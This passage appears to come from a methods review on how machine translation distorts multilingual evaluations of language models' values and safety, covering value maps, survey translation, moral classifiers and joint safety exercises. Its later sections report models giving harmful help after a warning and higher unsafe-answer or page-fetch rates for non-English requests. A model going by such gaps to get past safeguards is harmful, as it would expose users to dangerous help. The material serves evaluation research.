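The most useful control would be human-written text with the same content in every language. People could write 500 short answers to questions about family, work and morality, and professionals could translate them into all 25 languages. NLLB-200 would then translate every version into English, with the same settings as before, and UniVaR would encode the results. Because the content is fixed, every version would express the same values. If nearest neighbours still identified the source language well above the 4% expected by chance, the cause would have to be translation.

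The evaluator could compare the distances between languages in this control with those on the original map. If Korean and Japanese were close together and English was far from them in both the control and the map, the map would be weak evidence about values. If the control languages overlapped completely, the paper's interpretation would be much stronger.

Existing parallel texts such as FLORES-200 would allow an easy first version, but it would share the LIMA check's weakness. FLORES sentences come from news, travel guides and children's books, so UniVaR might fail to separate the languages there even if it does detect translation in advice. Separating them would therefore be more informative than failing to. In either version, if all the texts were originally written in English, the human translations would be more English-like than a model's answers and might show fainter signs of translation.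 Writing the originals in several languages would reduce that problem.

Valentini and colleagues used the same principle when they translated both human-written and model-written English with Google Translate. Any difference between the two sets of translations had to come from the texts, because the translator was the same.

Three other controls need no new writing:

| Control | Expected result if the map shows values | Expected result if it shows marks of translation |
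|---|---|---|
| Encode the translated-back questions without the answers | Languages overlap | Languages separate |
| Translate English answers into Chinese and back | Answers stay near the English cluster | Answers move towards the Chinese cluster |
| Translate the original answers with a different system | Groups stay the same | Some groups change |

These controls matter more for low-resource languages. Cahyawijaya and colleagues chose their 25 languages as high-resource for the models they studied, but the list includes Swahili, Haitian Creole and Quechua. NLLB-200 scores only 33.9 on chrF++ when translating Quechua into English, compared with 71.3 for Portuguese. At that level, the translations would contain outright errors as well as the subtler marks of translation, and Quechua answers could form their own cluster simply because the English is bad.

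### Comparing values without translated answers

An evaluator can also ask models to choose from fixed options, so that the result doesn't depend on how a translator words an answer. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models 600 questions about personal conflicts, in English and in 12 other languages. In one task, the models chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation. They chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in English and 28.8% in the other languages.

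The translated questions could still have affected the results, because NLLB-200 had produced them. If a conflict sounds milder in Korean, it calls for a milder response. Won and Hu tested for this in a related comparison where models answered in English while posing as native speakers of the other languages. These personas chose confrontation 32.3% of the time, more often than the models did when working in those languages. Won and Hu then kept only the questions that stayed very close to the original after round-trip translation, which left 463 of the 600 in Spanish but only 139 in Japanese. The difference kept the same direction in all 12 languages.

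Won and Hu's open-ended results are less certain. Answers written in the other languages scored as more formal than the personas' answers, but some of that formality may have come from translation, which the personas' answers didn't go through. The filter removed badly translated questions but didn't check the translated answers. Won and Hu also warn that their results describe models and are not evidence about real speakers of these languages, and the same caution applies to the UniVaR map.

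Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, avoided answers altogether. They gave models pairs of contrasting texts, such as a request for help making breakfast and a request for help making a bomb, and recorded the models' internal activity as lists of numbers. For each language, they averaged the differences:

v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

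If r₊ and r₋ are the numbers for the two texts in a pair, and translation adds the same mark *t* to both, subtracting one from the other removes the mark, because (r₊ + t) − (r₋ + t) = r₊ − r₋. A mark that affects only one of the texts, such as a mistranslated "bomb", doesn't cancel. UniVaR doesn't do this subtraction, so even a constant mark stays in the numbers it compares.

On new pairs of texts, using the direction v to tell the two sides apart worked more than 81% of the time in 10 of the 12 languages in BLOOMZ-7B1's training data, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the model represents a difference between harmful and harmless requests in those languages, but not what it would advise a user. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which rules out most commercial systems. Xu and colleagues used Google Translate to produce the non-English texts, and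 the labels for what counts as moral or fair came from English data sets.

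## How translation changes value-laden statements

A value-laden statement expresses or asks for a judgment about what is good, right, permitted or important. The judgment often depends on one or two short words, so a fluent, on-topic translation can still change it. Machine translation usually preserves the general kind of moral concern in a text, but there is much less evidence that it preserves how strong a judgment is or which side the speaker takes.

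### Ways the meaning can shift

Human translators change the meaning of such statements too. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, asked native speakers of several languages to compare the official World Values Survey questionnaire in their language with the English one. Four of the examples below come from these speakers. The French example is from Thellmann and colleagues, and the Polish one is from Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*.

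| What changes | English | Translation | Meaning of the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moral judgment becomes a factual one | Wrong | French: *Faux* | False |
| A claim becomes easier to accept | When a mother works for pay, the children suffer | Vietnamese | When a mother spends too much time working, the children suffer |
| A duty loses part of its content | Adult children's duty to give their parents long-term care | Mandarin | The duty without the words "long-term care" |
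| A concept becomes narrower | Crime | Hausa: *ta'addanci* | Terrorism |
| A concept becomes broader | Religion | Swahili: *imani* | Faith, which need not be religious |
| The tone gets coarser and the speaker gets a gender | Sleeping with her | Polish: *przeleciałem ją* | A crude phrase for sex, spoken by a man |

Thellmann and colleagues tested a model that answered the "Wrong" item correctly in English but incorrectly in French. One item isn't enough to show that the word caused the failure, but "false" is an odd answer to a question about whether someone behaved badly.

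Even sincere answers to the Vietnamese question would mislead an evaluator, because people who think mothers should have jobs can still agree that too much work is bad for the children. Vietnamese respondents, or a model answering in Vietnamese, would then look more traditional than they are.

Statements of obligation are easy to mistranslate because they depend on small grammatical words. English "must not" forbids something, but its word-for-word German equivalent, *muss nicht*, means "doesn't have to". A translator that renders the English word for word turns a ban into a permission. In the Mandarin example, the missing words change how much children owe their parents, and it is easier to agree that they owe something than that they owe years of care.

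Some concepts have no equivalent in another language. The Chinese *xiào*, usually translated as "filial piety", covers both respect for parents and a duty towards them that "respect" alone doesn't convey. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) found that a standard scheme for coding moral content put both this duty and loyalty to institutions under "authority". They separated the two because their English-language dilemmas were mostly about families and their Chinese ones mostly about institutions.

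A native speaker can object to a good translation. Kazemi and colleagues' Russian reader pointed out that *domashnyaya khozyayka* means something like "owner who is at home". But it is also the ordinary Russian term for a housewife, so the survey's translators probably chose well.

The Polish example contains two changes. In the English post, the writer asks whether it was wrong to sleep with a woman to break up a couple, without revealing their own gender. Polish past-tense verbs usually show the speaker's gender, so the translation had to specify one, and it made the writer a man. This would spoil a test of whether models judge men and women alike. The translation also replaced a neutral phrase with a crude one, which could make the writer seem more callous.

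Sample translations in a prompt can also be coarser than the original. Skórski wrote separate instructions for Reddit and Twitter posts, and in both he told the translator to preserve tone exactly. But the sample translation for Twitter replaces "smh" ("shaking my head"), a mild sign of disapproval, with a strong Polish swear word. Anyone who gives a language model sample translations should check their tone as well as their accuracy.

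Translation can soften a statement, for example by turning "you should not" into "it may be better not to". In safety tests, this can make a refusal harder to recognise.

Politeness causes a similar problem to gender. In French, "Should you obey your parents?" has to become either *Dois-tu obéir à tes parents ?* (for a child or a friend) or *Devez-vous obéir à vos parents ?* (for an adult stranger or a group). A model might reasonably advise a child to obey and an adult to decide for themselves.

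### Moral categories after translation into Polish

The most encouraging evidence comes from Skórski's study of social media posts. It uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological framework that sorts moral concerns into types. The study uses five: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity (purity and religion). Trained annotators had already labelled 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter by these types. Skórski had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate all of them into Polish for about $200.

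The average similarity between a post and its translation was 0.889, compared with about 0.30 for unrelated texts. Similarity was measured with LaBSE, an encoder that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, even across languages. Claude Sonnet also checked about 200 translations from each of ten groups of posts. It found no problems in 94.6% of them and serious errors, such as reversed meanings or untranslated passages, in 1.5%.

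Skórski then trained one set of classifiers to recognise the five concerns in the English posts and another to recognise them in the Polish translations. These are their AUC scores (the chance that a classifier ranks a post with the concern above one without it):

| Concern | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
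| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

The largest loss in the table, 0.019, means the classifier ranks about two more of every 100 pairs of posts in the wrong order. Losses were larger in some groups of posts, up to 0.047 for authority in tweets about the slogan "All Lives Matter".

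These losses are small, but the labels are too coarse to show many of the changes in the first table. Each type covers both sides of an argument. A sentence about whether a daughter should obey her father is about authority whether it says she should or should not, so the label would still be right if a translator dropped the "not".

The labels also came from people who read the original English. If a sincere appeal to loyalty sounds sarcastic in Polish, the translation still keeps the loyalty label, and predicting that label counts as correct. Polish speakers would have to label a sample of the translations to show whether they see the same concerns. Skórski lists this as future work.

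A third weakness is that the Polish classifiers learned from translated posts. If the translator made every post a little cruder, the classifiers would learn to recognize each concern in cruder Polish. An evaluator who uses translate-then-score usually has a classifier trained on ordinary English, which can't adapt to the translator's changes.

The checks are also less independent than they look. Claude Sonnet both translated the posts and judged the translations, and an LLM judge had already guided revisions to the translation prompts. A model that misreads an idiom when translating may misread it again when judging. The similarity score and the main classifiers both rely on LaBSE, which is trained to represent translations of the same sentence similarly. Skórski repeated part of the classifier test with a different model, mDeBERTa, and the gaps stayed below 0.02, which makes it less likely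 that LaBSE alone produced the result.

Authority had the largest loss in both collections. Skórski attributes this to differences in how Polish people express authority, not to translation errors. But the Polish classifiers received only Claude's translations of English posts, so some loss in translation is at least as plausible an explanation.

Skórski's results are good support for using translated posts to train a Polish classifier of moral topics, but much weaker support for translating a chatbot's answers to measure how firmly it defends a position.

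### Value labels on text translated into English

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, worked with text translated into English, the direction that translate-then-score uses. Their data set, ValueEval'24, contains 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Human annotators labelled them with 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, personal security and concern for nature. Only about 14% of the sentences in the English release were originally in English. The rest were machine-translated from eight languages, including Turkish, Hebrew and Greek.

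Yeste and Rosso warn that machine translation can replace a value-laden word with a near-synonym, translate hedges too literally or too smoothly, and flatten culture-specific expressions. Tools that count words from a fixed list are the most vulnerable, because they miss a listed word like "duty" if it is translated as "task" and "task" isn't on the list.

Yeste and Rosso also tested whether translation affected their own classifier. When they compared samples with similar numbers of values, the classifier's F1 score was slightly lower on translated sentences than on sentences first written in English. The difference was 0.001, 0.011 and 0.032 in three training runs, and it was within the range of chance in two of them. Without this matching, the F1 score was higher on the translated sentences, at 0.320 compared with 0.254. But 54.4% of the translated sentences expressed at least one value,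 compared with 28.3% of the English ones, and rare labels are harder to predict.

They reasonably conclude that translation does no detectable harm, but a small loss is still possible because all three differences are in the same direction. As in the Polish study, the classifier was trained mostly on translated text, so it may have handled translations better than an ordinary English classifier would.

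The test of word counts was less reassuring but also inconclusive. Adding word counts from a psychological dictionary raised the score by 0.010 on original English and by 0.004 on translations. The smaller gain on translations is consistent with the warning, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Translating a list of moral words

Researchers can also translate the measuring tool instead of the texts. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, which scores English words by how strongly they signal each moral concern. They used Meta's SeamlessM4T to translate the words into five languages and back, and native speakers checked the doubtful ones. The average similarity between the original and back-translated words was 0.81 for Hindi, 0.78 for Russian, 0.76 for Spanish, 0.74 for Chinese and 0.68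 for Arabic.

These scores are lower than the 0.889 for Polish posts, but they aren't comparable with it, because the studies used different encoders and single words are harder to translate than whole posts. The English word "right" can mean correct, morally good, an entitlement or the opposite of left, and a dictionary entry has no surrounding sentence to show which is meant. The round trip also involves two translations, so a score may be low because the translation back into English is poor, even if the Arabic word is fine.

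The scores show that the tool may not work equally well in every language. Farid and colleagues used the dictionaries to measure moral language in a model's explanations of its judgments, and found less of it in Hindi than in the other languages, even though Hindi had the best round-trip score. The model may really have used less moral language in Hindi, or the Hindi entries may have been accurate but not matched the word forms the model used, which a round trip can't detect.

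*Beyond English* (Cheng and Hale, 2025) compares four methods of finding moral concerns in Chinese text, three of which avoid translation. One method applies English tools to machine translations. The others use word lists made for Chinese, smaller multilingual models, and large language models. Each has a weakness. For example, a Chinese word list misses moral views expressed without moral words, and a large language model may apply an American idea of authority to a Chinese text. Choosing between the methods requires labels from native readers, as it does for toxic text.

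### What survey researchers do

Survey researchers faced these problems long before language models existed, because answers from different countries can't be compared if people were answering different questions. Their traditional check was back-translation, in which a second translator translates the questionnaire back into the source language without seeing the original. Evaluators now do the same with software and call it round-trip translation.

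Back-translation catches missing sentences and gross mistakes, but it can miss the errors that matter for values. If the answer option "Wrong" is mistranslated as *Faux* ("false"), a translator could easily turn it back into "Wrong", because the French word can mean that in other contexts. The two English versions would match, and the mistake would stay in the French. Back-translation can also make a good translation look wrong, since a natural Vietnamese idiom may come back as a different English phrase, and the method leaves out the respondents, who will read only the translation.

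Many large surveys use *team translation*. Two or more translators work independently, then meet with a reviewer who knows what each question is supposed to measure. Where their versions differ, they discuss why and choose or write a better one. The team then tests the questions on native speakers and records its decisions. Disagreements help the team notice words such as "duty" or "religion" that have several possible translations.

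#### Measurement invariance

Even a careful translation can change how people respond, so survey researchers also test the answers. *Measurement invariance* means that a questionnaire relates to the attitude it measures in the same way in every group or language. The usual model of an answer is:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here *x* is the answer to one question and *η* is the attitude behind it. The loading *λ* is how much the answer changes when the attitude changes. The intercept *τ* is the expected answer when *η* is zero, and *ε* covers everything else that affects the answer. Researchers fit this model to several questions about the same attitude and check how much of it is the same in every language:

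| Level | What has to be the same in each language | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which attitude | The general structure of people's attitudes |
| Metric | The loadings (λ) as well | How an attitude relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts (τ) as well | Average scores |

Different translation problems violate different levels of invariance. If the Swahili word for "religion" covers any kind of faith, answers may depend less on how religious people are, which lowers *λ*. The Vietnamese question about mothers is easier to agree with, which raises *τ*. Suppose English and Vietnamese respondents hold identical views (*η* = 2) and *λ* = 1 in both languages. If *τ* is 1.0 in English and 1.6 in Vietnamese, the average answers are 3.0 and 3.6, so Vietnamese respondents wrongly appear 0.6 points more traditional.

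Claims that a model holds different values in two languages are usually based on comparing averages, which requires scalar invariance, the strictest of the three levels. This requirement applies to questionnaires, and a similar one applies to methods such as UniVaR that compare translated answers.

Invariance is difficult to test on a single model because the statistics require many respondents, usually hundreds, whose attitudes really differ. If one chatbot answers the same question 500 times, most of the variation comes from random sampling of words. An evaluator could treat many models as the respondents, but models trained on similar data may be too alike.

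### Giving value surveys to models

A questionnaire's results can show signs of a shifted scale even without a formal test. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in several languages. Respondents rate how well statements such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country" describe them, on a five-point scale from "does not describe me at all" to "describes me extremely well". Four models answered in both English and Chinese, and the study reports each model's average score on six moral foundations. The English score was higher in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Averaged over the six foundations, the difference ranged from 0.2 to 1.3 points, depending on the model.

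If the models held different values in Chinese, some foundations should probably have scored higher and others lower. Lower scores on almost everything look more like a change in how the models used the scale. The Chinese for "extremely well" might sound stronger than the English, or models might choose moderate options more often in Chinese. The models may also give less weight to every kind of moral concern in Chinese, but that is a strange conclusion to draw from a questionnaire. Comparing how the foundations rank within each language would be safer than comparing their average scores, because a shift that affects every question equally doesn't change the ranking.

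#### The official wording or a new translation

An evaluator who gives the World Values Survey to a model can use the official questionnaire in each language or make a new translation from English. Kazemi and colleagues used the official versions. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo 94 questions in 21 country-language combinations, told each model to answer as a citizen of the country, and compared its answers with the national averages. They left known translation problems in place because people in those countries had answered the same flawed questions.

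A study that compares a model with people should give the model the same question wording that the people answered. An earlier study by Anthropic researchers has been criticised for having a language model translate the questions. If Vietnamese people answered a question about mothers who work "too much" and the model answers one about mothers who work for pay, a difference between their answers is little evidence that their values differ.

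Using the official translations would be wrong for comparing a model with itself across languages. In one official questionnaire, a claim about working mothers is harsher in English than in Vietnamese, so the model's answers could differ even if its views don't. The evaluator needs the closest possible match in meaning, which may require correcting the official version.

Leaving out the questions with known flaws would avoid the problem but also remove a lot of material. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), a study of the values of Chinese models, uses only the survey's 19 questions on ethical values, partly because some other questions have no answers from Chinese participants. Even this small set has a known discrepancy. The Mandarin version of the question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife omits "for a man", though this hardly changes the meaning.

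Kazemi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the lowest-resource languages as for the highest-resource ones. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the human average by at least 50%, which could explain part of the gap. On a scale of 1 to 10, an answer of 3 is an error if people in a country average 2, but an answer of 5 is not an error if they average 8. Countries whose people give more low scores would therefore tend to have higher error rates. The unfamiliar wording that the Shona reader noticed may also have confused the model more than people.

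### Whether wording moves answers as much as language does

When a model judges a dilemma differently in English and Chinese, the causes may include the translation, how the model reads Chinese, and how it reasons when it writes in Chinese. Li and colleagues partly separated these causes using dilemmas in which someone asks whether they behaved badly. In one, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

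The team used 847 English dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese test, and translated each set into the other language. Nine models judged them in all four combinations: an English or Chinese story, with instructions to reason in English or Chinese. For each model, the effect of the story's language is

Δ_story = ½ (|Y(C, E) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(E, C)|)

*Y* is the percentage of cases in which the model blames the person asking. The first letter in brackets is the language of the story and the second is the language of the reasoning. The formula for the effect of the reasoning language is the same, except that the first letter stays fixed and the second changes.

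Changing the story's language moved the percentage by 3.5 points on average, and changing the reasoning language moved it by 7.2 points. The model reads the same story both times in the second comparison, so an error in translating the story can't explain the larger effect. The 3.5 points combine any effect of the translation with the effect of reading another language, so the wording of the translated stories probably mattered less in this study than the language in which the models reasoned.

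Li and colleagues first used DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B as translators, then repeated the experiment with Google Translate. Both times, the reasoning language had about twice the effect of the story's language. The result therefore doesn't depend on one translator's tendencies, though all three systems could share some of them.

The effect of translation could be larger than 3.5 points. If mistranslation makes a model blame the person in ten dilemmas and forgive them in ten others, the percentage stays the same although 20 verdicts have changed. The effects of translation and reading could also partly cancel out in the total. The instruction to reason in Chinese also included the statement that the model was a native Chinese speaker, so some of the 7.2 points may come from that role and not from the language.

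Farid and colleagues looked for gaps between languages that remain without translation. They used UniMoral, which has dilemmas and human judgments collected separately in six languages. Averaged over 13 open models, agreement with the human judgments was highest in English (F1 score of 0.75) and lowest in Arabic (0.47) and Hindi (0.32). They conclude that translation alone can't explain the differences between languages.

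This evidence is convincing for this test, but it doesn't measure how much translation adds on others. Each language had only 194 dilemmas, written and judged by different people, and some sets may have been harder. The Hindi score is also lower than guessing between two actions would normally produce, which suggests a problem beyond moral judgment, such as answers the scoring program couldn't read.

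People may be less sensitive to translation than these cases imply. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, gave readers plot summaries of 14 novels in 14 languages and asked each reader for the moral of one story. All the versions were machine-translated except those in a story's original language. Readers of a translation agreed with one another about the moral as much as readers of the original did.

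This test would probably have missed a modest effect. Only 14 of the 196 texts were in the original language, with three readers each. Wu and Piper measured agreement by the similarity of the morals, which averaged 0.42 between readers of different languages and only 0.011 more between readers of the same language. Since this measure barely changed with the readers' language, a few mistranslated words are unlikely to affect it. The moral of a whole plot also depends on many sentences, whereas the meaning of a survey question may depend on one verb.

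No published study seems to have made the most direct comparison for surveys, which is to give the same model the official version and a machine-translated version of the same questions in the same language. This would be easy to do. If a model's average answer in Vietnamese changes by 0.4 points when only the wording changes, a difference of 0.5 points between Vietnamese and English is poor evidence that the model holds different values in the two languages.

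## Translation in multilingual safety tests

In a multilingual safety test, translation or judging errors can create false safety gaps between languages, as with the Swahili chatbot. A model's poor grasp of a language can also hide a real gap, because an irrelevant answer looks harmless. Recent studies separate some of these causes, but none separates them all.

### What the translation has to preserve

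A translated question has to keep the intent of the original. If the English question is "How can I open a locked car that isn't mine?" and the translator drops the last three words, the model receives a question that anyone who has lost a key might ask. A helpful answer is then reasonable, but a judge who compares it with the English original will label it harmful. Al Sahili and colleagues therefore required translations to neither soften nor intensify a request. Some tests also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, to check whether a model refuses too much, and the translation has to keep them harmless.

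If the evaluator also translates the answers, the translation has to preserve how useful each one would be to a wrongdoer. It can make a dangerous answer look useless by dropping a step, or make a useless answer look competent by turning broken Igbo into smooth English.

The translation also has to preserve whether the answer is a refusal. This is easy with "I can't help with that", but "It would be better to speak to the owner" may be a polite refusal or just advice, and a small change of tone in translation can make it read as either one.

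### The joint exercise in ten languages

The government institutes published the report on their joint exercise in June 2025, and a research-paper version followed in January 2026. Translating their 699 English prompts produced more than 6,000 prompts in other languages. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, answered them. A third model judged the answers, and people fluent in each language checked its labels.

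Vij and colleagues report that the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese labels, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. The rate was 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. Translation of the answers can't explain the disagreement, because only the prompts were translated and the judge read each answer as the model had written it.

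A lack of training text doesn't explain this order, since Japanese has far more text than Swahili. The rates aren't strictly comparable, though. Telugu had only one annotator, and the Cantonese prompts didn't include attempts to get around a model's safeguards. That category had the most disagreement in the non-English languages that included it.

The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. The judge often accepted these answers and the annotators didn't. The Japanese team published detailed counts for 400 answers from each model:

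| | Judge | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| First model: unacceptable answers | 41 | 81 |
| First model: refusals | 67 | 152 |
| Second model: unacceptable answers | 11 | 30 |
| Second model: refusals | 150 | 224 |

If the team had used only the judge, it would have reported about 10% of the first model's answers as unacceptable instead of 20%. The judge never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted. But the annotators could see its verdicts while they worked, which may have made them agree with it more often.

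### Literal wording, foreign names and local law

Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation isn't enough. In one of their examples, the English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy", and a model might reasonably agree to copy handwriting. In another, the translator changed the English word "Hello" to the Malay spelling "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" isn't an English word, a reason unrelated to safety.

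The rules required translators to leave personal names unchanged. In Farsi, this produced prompts that mixed two scripts running in opposite directions, and the annotator couldn't tell how much the mixture affected the answers. Writing names in the local script also caused problems. One Telugu prompt was a question about the ethnicity of Atsushi Kuwata, a pupil at Bunkyo High School. A model correctly declined to give private information, but it had misunderstood the question, reading the name and school as "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School".

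The law also differs between places. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would respect the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotator was applying Canadian law, under which that copyright expired at the start of 2016, so the prompt could not have tested this even if it had been translated perfectly.

Many answers were not in the language of the prompt. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and one answered 62% of a set of Japanese prompts in English. The Telugu results still show how the model responds to Telugu prompts, but they are weak evidence about the safety of answers written in Telugu. An evaluator who translates answers has to detect their language first, or the translator will treat English text as Telugu.

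When an answer was acceptable in English but not in another language, or the reverse, the two answers really did differ in content more than 80% of the time. Vij and colleagues find this encouraging because it means that annotators' personal standards played a small part. Translation could still have caused some of these differences, because a model may agree to "copy" handwriting in one language and refuse to "forge" it in another when the translation has changed the request.

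### Indirect refusals

English refusals usually begin with something like "I cannot". Farsi answers often began with an explanation and refused later, or offered a legal alternative without refusing outright. The judge recognised Farsi refusals only when they came at the start of the answer. In Korean, too, some answers dealt with the legal problem without explicitly refusing to help, and the reviewers disagreed about how to label them.

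Vij and colleagues suggest that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi are less direct because a blunt refusal would be impolite in those cultures. That is plausible, but the exercise didn't test it. A model may also have learned a vaguer style because it saw fewer refusals in those languages during training.

Missed refusals distort comparisons. In the Japanese counts above, the first model's refusal rate is 38% by the annotators' labels and 17% by the judge's. Anyone who used the judge to compare Japanese with English could mistake a difference in how politely the model refuses for a difference in safety.

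An indirect refusal can also be less safe. When a user argued for denying girls an education, the English answer condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer said that girls could benefit from education and only hinted at disagreement. Both counted as acceptable. A binary label can't record that difference, so the Korean team recommends grading answers on several levels.

### What the next exercise changed

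Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe the institutes' following exercise. It tested agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a file search. The institutes translated 156 tasks and 132 tools into each of eight languages, and they changed their method in several ways:

- They machine-translated the agent's general instructions and the judge's instructions into the language of the task.
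- They adapted some names and local references. The Farsi team wrote personal names in Farsi script, and the Hindi team replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money.
- They tried to keep each task consistent with its tools. If a task names a person in Hindi and the contact list has the name in English, the agent can't find the person.
- They used two judges instead of one and kept the verdicts out of the annotators' main worksheet.

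These changes address faults in the first exercise, but nobody has measured how much they helped. The judges disagreed with the annotators more often than before, on 15% to 36% of the labels for one judge and 23% to 41% for the other, depending on the language. But the tasks and models were also different, and judging a series of actions is harder than judging one answer.

Translating the agents' tools also created new errors. In a Hindi task, one agent failed because it translated the names into English, while another kept them in Hindi and succeeded. Seah and colleagues report that mismatches between translated tasks and tools sometimes made the tools fail, and that uneven translation quality made their safety results less reliable.

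### Labels on original and translated answers

The joint exercises left the answers in their original languages. In October 2026, Nawal and colleagues reported what happens to the labels when an evaluator translates the answers into English, using the GPT-4o comparison described earlier. GPT-4o gave an answer and its NLLB-200 translation the same label, harmful or not harmful, in 72.4% to 94.7% of cases. For Igbo and Swahili, the team also had Microsoft's translator translate some of the same answers:

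| Answers | NLLB-200 and original agree (%) | Microsoft and original agree (%) | NLLB-200 and Microsoft agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo, request in Igbo | 72.4 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Igbo, request in English | 85.8 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Swahili, request in Swahili | 83.1 | 82.4 | 89.2 |
| Swahili, request in English | 90.1 | 92.8 | 90.4 |
| Lao, request in Lao | 82.7 | – | – |
| Haitian Creole, request in Haitian Creole | 94.7 | – | – |

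GPT-4o may have misread some of the Igbo originals or judged the English more strictly, so the 27.6% in the first row isn't necessarily the share of answers that NLLB-200 mistranslated.

Many of the answers were probably borderline. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful, so moving from 2 to 3 changes the label. When the team counted only scores of 4 or 5 as harmful, agreement rose to between 89.9% and 94.6%. Some of that rise is expected by chance, because two labels are more likely to match when fewer answers count as harmful.

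Changing the judge affected the labels about as much as translating the answers did. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o, reading the same untranslated answers, agreed on 72.7% of the labels in Lao and 86.4% in Swahili, with Igbo and Haitian Creole in between. In Lao, replacing the judge changed more labels than translation did, although the two comparisons used different samples.

The last column of the table is the best evidence that translation matters. GPT-4o was given only English text in that comparison, so its ability in Igbo can't have affected the result. Yet it labeled the two translations of the same Igbo answer differently 27.4% of the time. Either the translations differed in meaning or small differences in wording changed the label. In both cases, an evaluator using the other translator would have reported different labels.

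### Label changes in translated questions

Al Sahili and colleagues looked for the same kind of change in the questions, using a method they call *reasoning-guided translation*. A reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote three sets of translation instructions, and the team tested each set with five translation models on 70 Thai items. They chose GPT-5-mini with the instructions that stressed the purpose of each test, then used this pairing for all 11 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Turkish. The trial mainly checked format, missing numbers and refusals to translate, so it didn't show which pairing best preserved meaning.

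To test whether translation preserved meaning, Google's Gemma 3 12B was used to label 1,213 safety prompts as harmful or benign, in English and in every translation. The translation got the same label as the English prompt 92.6% of the time. Of the prompts labeled harmful in English, 6.7% were labeled benign after translation, which looks like a serious loss of intent.

But Gemma matched the data sets' own labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts, where translation played no part. On the translations it matched them 85.2% to 88.4% of the time, depending on the language, with an average of about 86.7%. Since there are only two labels, every change either spoils a correct label or fixes a wrong one:

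spoiled + fixed = 100 − 92.6 = 7.4

spoiled − fixed = 88.7 − 86.7 = 2.0

This gives 4.7% spoiled and 2.7% fixed, so more than a third of the changes moved towards the correct label, which wouldn't normally happen if the translator were weakening requests. Some of the 4.7% is probably also due to Gemma's inconsistency, but measuring how much would require human labels for the translations.

The labels changed least on plainly harmful requests. Agreement was 99.2% on StrongREJECT, a set of such requests, and about 90% on two sets that deliberately include borderline cases. This may be because Gemma is less certain about borderline prompts, though small changes in wording also matter more there.

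When shown each translation next to its English source, Gemma rated only 0.3% of the safety and conversation items as softened. That figure is probably too low, because LLM judges tend to be lenient in such comparisons. The true rate of softened requests may well lie between 0.3% and 6.7%, a range too wide to use for correcting a safety score.

### What a simple comparison with English leaves open

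A small test from September 2026 used NLLB-200 to translate its prompts into five languages. The evaluators counted 35 unsafe answers out of 375 in those languages and none out of 75 in English.

Chance is a poor explanation. If the true rate in English were also 9.3%, and the answers were independent, the probability of finding no unsafe answers among 75 would be less than one in a thousand. But the counts fit several other explanations:

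- The safeguards are weaker in the five languages.
- NLLB-200 made some requests vaguer or milder, and the safeguards didn't respond to them.
- The safeguards respond less to awkward wording in any language, and only the English prompts were free of it.
- The scoring was stricter for the other languages than for English.

Several of these could be true at once. Testing more prompts of the same kind would make the 9.3% figure more precise but wouldn't show which explanations account for it.

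In their main experiment, Nawal and colleagues gave ten models harmful requests that included a web address and recorded whether each model fetched the page. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of English requests and 67.4% of requests in six other languages. Because fetching a page is a recorded action, these figures don't depend on how strict a judge is.

Three LLM judges also checked the Igbo requests, and all three accepted 202 of the 296. On those 202, the gap between Igbo and English was 23.3 points, compared with 27.5 on the full set. Poor translations therefore seem to explain only a small part of the gap.

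With a second translator, the gap in four commercial models fell from 34.2 points to 29.7 for Igbo and from 4.3 to 1.0 for Hindi. A four-point gap found with only one translator may therefore come from the translation rather than the model. Nawal and colleagues couldn't find native speakers to check the requests, so even the Igbo result depends on LLM judges' reading of Igbo.

### When weak ability looks like safety

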